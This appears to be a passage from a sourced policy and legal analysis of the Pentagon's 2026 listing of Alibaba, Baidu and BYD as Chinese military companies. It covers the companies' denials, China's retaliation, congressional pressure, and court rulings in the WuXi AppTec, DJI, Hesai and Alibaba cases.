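Baidu first responded in February 2026, when the Pentagon briefly posted a list that included it. "We categorically reject the inclusion", a spokesperson said in a statement reported by The Edge Singapore, adding that "no evidence has been produced" to show that Baidu was a military company. After the June listing, Baidu (2026) said it was "neither a Chinese military company nor a military-civil fusion contributor" and that there was "no justification" for including it. Like Alibaba, it told investors the restrictions on Pentagon contracts would not affect its business.

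Baidu's complaint about evidence is fair when applied to the Pentagon's notice, which gives conclusions about the company but no supporting documents. But Baidu's June statement was just as short on detail. It did not mention MIIT or SASAC, so it did not deny having worked with either.

### BYD

The allegations against BYD concern cars, batteries and factories, and have little to do with AI. Scott relied mainly on a 2019 report from the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a lobby group for US industry. He said the Alliance had found that BYD played a significant role in military-civil fusion and helped to bring advanced foreign technology back to China. As evidence, he listed BYD's cooperation with a weapons base linked to the PLA, its research in military-civil fusion zones, a national award for military-related collaboration, and close ties to the telecoms company Huawei.

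Work with a weapons base would be a much more direct military link than anything in the Pentagon's entry for BYD. But Scott did not say which base, when BYD worked with it or what the company did there. The Alliance also has an interest in keeping Chinese competitors out of the American market, and its report was six years old when Scott cited it.

Scott's other evidence was weaker. The defence act for 2024 bars the Pentagon from buying BYD's batteries starting in October 2027, and he wrote that this was "because of this connection" to the Chinese military. The ban shows that Congress did not want the Pentagon to depend on BYD, but it is not separate proof of a military tie. Scott also mentioned a May 2025 letter in which the House Homeland Security Committee asked BYD's American business whether China had ever asked it to comply with intelligence and data laws, but he did not report an answer.

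The Pentagon's grounds overlap with the Alliance's report in one respect, because both refer to military-civil fusion zones. The Pentagon did not name the zone, and its wording was vague: it stated that BYD "resides in or is affiliated with" such a zone, but that BOE "resides in" one. It also alleged that BYD is directly affiliated with SASAC, a claim it did not make about Alibaba or Baidu. It made the same claim about CATL and EVE Energy, two other battery makers, so the alleged tie may relate to how that industry works with state-owned companies.

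BYD said in June that it was "not a military enterprise" and that the Pentagon's decision "seriously contradicts the facts", according to The Commercial Dispatch's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD*. It promised to defend its interests "through all feasible administrative and legal means". It also denied being a military-civil fusion enterprise in a Hong Kong stock-exchange filing, according to Gasgoo's *BYD Responds to Inclusion in US Department of Defense "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026). BYD may well be right that it is not a military enterprise in the ordinary sense, but that does not address the Pentagon's claim about the zone.

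John McEntee, a former Trump White House official, called the inclusion of car makers "ridiculous" and argued that, by the same logic, "Ford and GM should be classified as American military companies". O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies* that McEntee lobbies for Tencent, which has been trying to get off the list. Trump himself seems to have been less worried about BYD than the Pentagon was. In January 2026 he said he would welcome Chinese carmakers such as BYD if they built American plants and hired American workers, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026).

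### The Chinese government's replies

Chinese officials have mostly attacked the list as a whole. In November 2025 the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overbroadly defining national security" and "unjustifiably suppressing Chinese enterprises". The embassy made the same complaint on the day of the June listing and added that Chinese companies obey the law wherever they do business. A few days later the Commerce Ministry said the United States was using national security as a pretext to hold back Chinese firms, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes US Over ‘Military’ Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026).

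China retaliated on 22 June. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American entities, and the Finance Ministry barred government bodies from buying products from 46 American companies. MOFCOM (2026) said China had "no choice" and called all the American companies "military-related enterprises".

In these statements, the officials did not discuss MIIT's or SASAC's dealings with Alibaba, Baidu or BYD. Both agencies are part of the Chinese government, so it could describe those dealings.

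### Whether a duty to assist the state is enough

Moolenaar argued in the House Select Committee on China's statement of November 2025 that Alibaba has "no choice" about handing over data. This argument does not depend on proof that the company has helped the PLA. The Pentagon expressed a related worry when it updated the list in 2025, saying that the PLA was seeking technology from companies and universities that "appear to be civilian entities".

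O'Keeffe writes that the Pentagon could in theory use this reasoning to justify listing almost any Chinese company with a presence in the United States, because Beijing requires private companies to work with the armed forces. In Moolenaar's view, that would reflect how China works.

TheStreet Pro's column *Alibaba pushes back on U.S. punishment as stock dips* argues that the Pentagon's test for "affiliation" is too loose. As the Pentagon uses the word, it requires no ownership or direct ties. By that standard, the column argues, Microsoft would be affiliated with the American military-industrial complex if the Pentagon had used Word or Excel to prepare its list. The comparison is a good objection to a vague use of "affiliation", but it doesn't address Moolenaar's concern that a Chinese company cannot refuse its government.

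Liao and Bacic are more practical. They accept that the law gives the Pentagon wide latitude, but they look for specific investments and contracts that would help justify a listing. This seems the better way to decide whether a company deserves the label. Alibaba's legal duty to help the Chinese state is a good reason not to store American military data on its servers, because Beijing could demand the data later. But a Chinese restaurant chain has the same duty, and the Pentagon did not cite it as a ground for listing any of the three companies.

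## What the Pentagon and the courts did

The Pentagon listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD eight months after telling Congress that they belonged on the list. In between, it posted a list naming all three and withdrew it about an hour later. Other Chinese companies have since won rulings against the Pentagon, and Alibaba has won protection from the lobbying rule. But no court has yet decided whether Alibaba, Baidu or BYD is a Chinese military company.

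### From the Feinberg letter to the June list

Feinberg sent his letter to the heads of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees on 7 October 2025. Bloomberg pointed out that this was about three weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce at their 30 October summit. The eight companies he named included WuXi AppTec as well as Alibaba, Baidu and BYD.

WuXi AppTec was still trying to persuade the Pentagon not to list it. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the effort in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). The company had arranged to meet Pentagon officials in October, but a lapse in government funding delayed the meeting until November. By then Feinberg had given Congress his conclusion, but WuXi AppTec did not know this when it met the officials.

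On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new list that included Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. About an hour later the Federal Register took it down at the Pentagon's request. Kharon obtained the withdrawal letter, which gave no explanation, and a Pentagon spokesperson said there was "nothing to announce at this time".

The Pentagon published the list again on 8 June and did not withdraw it this time. It had 188 entities, 65 of them new. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026), it matched the February version except for two memory-chip makers, Yangtze Memory Technologies and ChangXin Memory Technologies. The Pentagon had dropped both in February and restored them in June. Kharon reported that some analysts had guessed the Pentagon dropped them by mistake and withdrew the February list for that reason.

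A mistake of that kind could explain why the Pentagon pulled the list, but it should not take almost four months to put two names back. Diplomacy better explains the delay. The day before the February posting, Trump told reporters that he would visit China in April. He went in May, and the June list came out less than a month after he and Xi agreed in Beijing to pursue "strategic stability". No official has confirmed that the Pentagon was waiting for the visit. The Pentagon also faced a deadline, because the ban on direct contracts was due to begin on 30 June.

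The Pentagon does not seem to have used the extra time to reconsider WuXi AppTec. Its one-sentence justification in June was identical to the one in February, although the internal report behind the June version is dated 29 May. On 8 June, a few hours before the Pentagon posted the list, the company wrote to Feinberg to dispute every part of that sentence.

### How the June list compares with the December letter

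On the day of the listing, the House Select Committee on China named 16 of the 65 additions. Moolenaar and his colleagues had asked in December for five of them to be listed: BOE, RoboSense, Tianma, Unitree and WuXi AppTec. The rest included Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, the carmaker NIO and the router maker TP-Link.

DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Gotion are not among the 16 companies that the committee named. The Pentagon probably left them off the list, since the committee had good reason to announce the listing of DeepSeek, the most prominent AI developer in its letter. Less familiar companies from the letter, such as Kingsemi and LeiShen, could be among the 49 additions that the committee did not name. Being listed would change little for Shennan Circuits, because the contracting ban already covers it through AVIC.

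Feinberg named WuXi AppTec ten weeks before the December letter, so that letter cannot have prompted his conclusion about the company. The committee's February 2024 request might have contributed to it. According to Tang, WuXi AppTec called the listing "the product of political pressure", but Boasberg did not rule on that claim.

The lawmakers asked for WuXi AppTec to be listed even though Feinberg had already decided on it, so his earlier decision on Alibaba, Baidu and BYD may not be why they left those three out. They may not have known, however, that he had named WuXi AppTec.

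### Moolenaar's next requests

On 16 June, after the Pentagon had published the list, Moolenaar and Elise Stefanik, a member of the House Republican leadership, urged Hegseth to enforce the lobbying rule strictly. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Stefanik* (2026), they wanted the Pentagon to apply the rule to current as well as prospective contractors, to count research and planning as lobbying, and to cover lobbyists who work for a listed company's American subsidiaries.

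A month later he and Rick Scott wrote to the SEC again. In their letter of 17 July, described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Sen. Rick Scott Call on SEC to Restrict Capital Flows* (2026), they asked the regulator to consider restricting listed companies' access to American capital markets. They suggested marking the shares of "companies of concern" with a flag visible to investors and temporarily suspending trading in Chinese companies on a US sanctions list. The suspension might not cover Alibaba or Baidu, because a Section 1260H listing is not a formal sanction. Moolenaar's letter to Ted Leonsis about Alibaba came out the same month.

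### Alibaba's lawsuit and the lobbying rule

Alibaba sued the Pentagon on 23 June in the federal district court in San Jose, California, where Judge Eumi Lee has the case. According to *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (Dang, 2026), the company argued that "a regulator is not an affiliate", that the Pentagon lacked substantial evidence, and that it had denied Alibaba due process. The company also argued that the legal definition was unconstitutionally vague and that the lobbying rule violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

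Alibaba asked for urgent relief only from the lobbying rule. By early July all of its lobbyists had dropped it, Fortune (2026) reported. (A source told Reuters that Alibaba had fired dozens of them. Either way, it had lost its representation in Washington.)

On 5 July Lee temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing the rule against Alibaba. This was a limited victory, because the two sides had agreed to the order and Lee had not yet considered the arguments. Pentagon officials maintained that the rule "fully complies with the US Constitution" (The Edge Singapore). Alibaba said it would now have "proper channels to communicate our views" (Cao, 2026, *Alibaba wins reprieve on US lobbying after Pentagon blacklisted companies*). Cao and Dang both write for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

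Lee heard arguments on 27 August and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 October, this time over the Pentagon's opposition. The injunction bars the government from refusing a company a Pentagon contract because that company, its parent or its subsidiary does business with a firm that lobbies for Alibaba, according to Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The injunction is temporary, and Lee could still uphold the rule when she decides the case.

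She will decide separately whether to remove Alibaba from the list. Until then, the ban on Pentagon contracts with Alibaba stays in force. In Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026), the analyst Chelsey Tam called the injunction "a symbolic and procedural win". Tam expected the listing to keep deterring American investors and business partners.

The injunction protects firms that lobby for Alibaba, so it does not help Baidu or BYD. Two BYD subsidiaries brought their own First Amendment challenge to the lobbying rule in September. Baptista and Chen do not mention a lawsuit by Baidu in their survey of the litigation.

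Rulings in three other companies' cases are the best indication of how Alibaba's challenge to the listing itself might go. The table shows those three cases and Alibaba's.

| Company | Court | Date in 2026 | Decision | Position on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WuXi AppTec | District court, Washington | 7 August | Suspended the listing while the case continues | Removed in November |
| DJI | Appeals court, Washington | 14 August | Rejected three arguments, accepted one and sent the case back | Still listed |
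| Hesai | Appeals court, Washington | 18 August | Required notice and a chance to respond before a listing | On the June list |
| Alibaba | District court, San Jose | 26 October | Blocked the lobbying rule for Alibaba | Still listed |

### How the Pentagon misread its evidence on WuXi AppTec

The Pentagon had three grounds for listing WuXi AppTec: indirect ownership by SASAC, indirect affiliation with the defence-science agency SASTIND, and indirect affiliation with the PLA. It argued that any one was enough. WuXi AppTec therefore had to show that all three were probably unsound, and Boasberg agreed that they were.

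The ownership claim rested on a fund run by AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker overseen by SASAC. According to the Pentagon's sources, WuXi AppTec shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund, but the Pentagon took the figure to mean that the fund held 5.32 per cent of WuXi AppTec. The company calculated that such a stake would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. The fund really held about $200,000 of shares, or roughly 0.001 per cent of the company.

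In their December letter, Moolenaar and his colleagues had also cited an investment in WuXi AppTec by a military-civil fusion fund linked to AVIC. If they meant this one, as seems likely, their point was very weak, because the fund bought its shares on the open market and its money went to other shareholders rather than to WuXi AppTec.

The Pentagon relied on a Chinese government table of approved drug studies for the two affiliation claims. The Pentagon wrote that WuXi AppTec had received approval to carry out studies with universities under SASTIND and with a PLA hospital. In the table, drug companies such as Novo Nordisk were the applicants, and WuXi AppTec or a subsidiary appeared only as a "third-party laboratory". The table also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of the same universities. Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's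 logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company.

The judge left the Pentagon free to list WuXi AppTec again with an accurate explanation, and he did not find that the company was harmless. In November the Pentagon removed it "without prejudice to relisting", according to a notice quoted in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The timing helps WuXi AppTec because the White House budget office must publish its first list under the BIOSECURE Act by 18 December 2026, and a company can qualify for that list only if it is on the Section 1260H list.

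Two of Boasberg's observations could help Alibaba and Baidu. The law defines "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association", so the Pentagon has to show a close association, not just contact. A ministry's routine supervision of an internet company would fit that definition poorly. Boasberg also doubted, without deciding the question, that the law covers "indirect" affiliation, because the words "directly or indirectly" seem to apply only to ownership and control. If Lee adopts that reading, the Pentagon will no longer be able to use Alibaba's alleged affiliation with SASAC, which it describes as indirect, and will have to rely on MIIT. BYD would gain less, because the Pentagon alleges that BYD is directly affiliated with SASAC.

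Alibaba would find it harder than WuXi AppTec to get its listing suspended quickly. WuXi AppTec earned about 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue from American customers and showed that some were already cancelling work and moving to competitors. Alibaba and Baidu have played down the effect on their business, and Tam describes Alibaba's American business as negligible. Neither company would need to prove irreparable harm to win a final judgment, though.

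### Why DJI's case went back to the lower court

The DJI ruling is more encouraging for the Pentagon. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026), writing for three appeals judges, rejected most of DJI's challenge to its January 2025 listing.

One dispute was over whether DJI knowingly received government help through China's military planning system. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", one of 1,636, and a news article reported that these centres receive subsidies and tax breaks. DJI replied that the article did not prove it had received either. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had. They also rejected DJI's complaint that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan or Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same status.

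The Pentagon can therefore rely on a press report and a sensible inference from it. WuXi AppTec won because the Pentagon had misstated its sources, which is a much rarer error. If the Pentagon's file describes real projects between Alibaba and MIIT, Lee may well accept that the two are closely associated, even if she would not have drawn that conclusion herself.

DJI won on one point. The Pentagon had also found that the company contributes to China's defence industry, but had blacked out its entire explanation. The lower court upheld the finding using other information and government lawyers' arguments, according to DroneLife, and the appeals judges ruled that it should not have. They sent the case back for the lower court to examine the classified record. The headline of Business Today's *China’s DJI May Get Exemption From Pentagon Drone Ban List* (2026) overstates DJI's prospects, because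 the company remains listed. The Pentagon also gave new reasons for listing it in June 2026, which the appeals court did not rule on.

Alibaba, Baidu and BYD could raise the same objection, because the Pentagon calls all three contributors to China's defence industry but its published entries do not describe any contribution. But a company can also qualify through affiliation with a named state body, even if it contributes nothing. The law also allows the Pentagon to show classified evidence to the judge privately, so a company could lose because of material it never sees.

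### The right to respond before a listing

Four days after the DJI decision, the same appeals court gave Chinese companies a much broader victory. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) agreed with Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, that the Constitution required the Pentagon to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it.

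DJI had lost a similar argument because it claimed that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe of the world's leading drone maker. Hesai argued instead that the listing damaged its reputation and automatically barred it from certain government contracts. The judges held that those two effects together were enough, and that Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted.

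The Pentagon objected that a company with advance notice might hide its government ties, for instance by moving assets into new firms. Garcia accepted that the government could sometimes delay notice for security reasons, but the Pentagon had not explained why it needed to delay notice to Hesai, which it had already listed once. The same objection would be weak against Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, because they had known since November 2025 that the Pentagon wanted to list them and saw their names on the February list.

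The Hesai ruling gave the company a proper chance to respond, but the Pentagon could still keep it on the list afterwards. The ruling does not bind Lee, whose court is in California, but it would bind a district judge in Washington if Baidu or BYD challenged its listing there. Alibaba notified Lee of a recent court decision on 20 August, two days after the Hesai ruling, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

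Alibaba's reassurances to investors may also weaken its claim to a right to respond. In a footnote, Garcia noted that Hesai had not disavowed an interest in the government contracts and funding it was losing. He left open whether a company that had disavowed such an interest would have the same right. Alibaba has said publicly that it does no business related to US military procurement, so the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that the contracting ban takes nothing from it.
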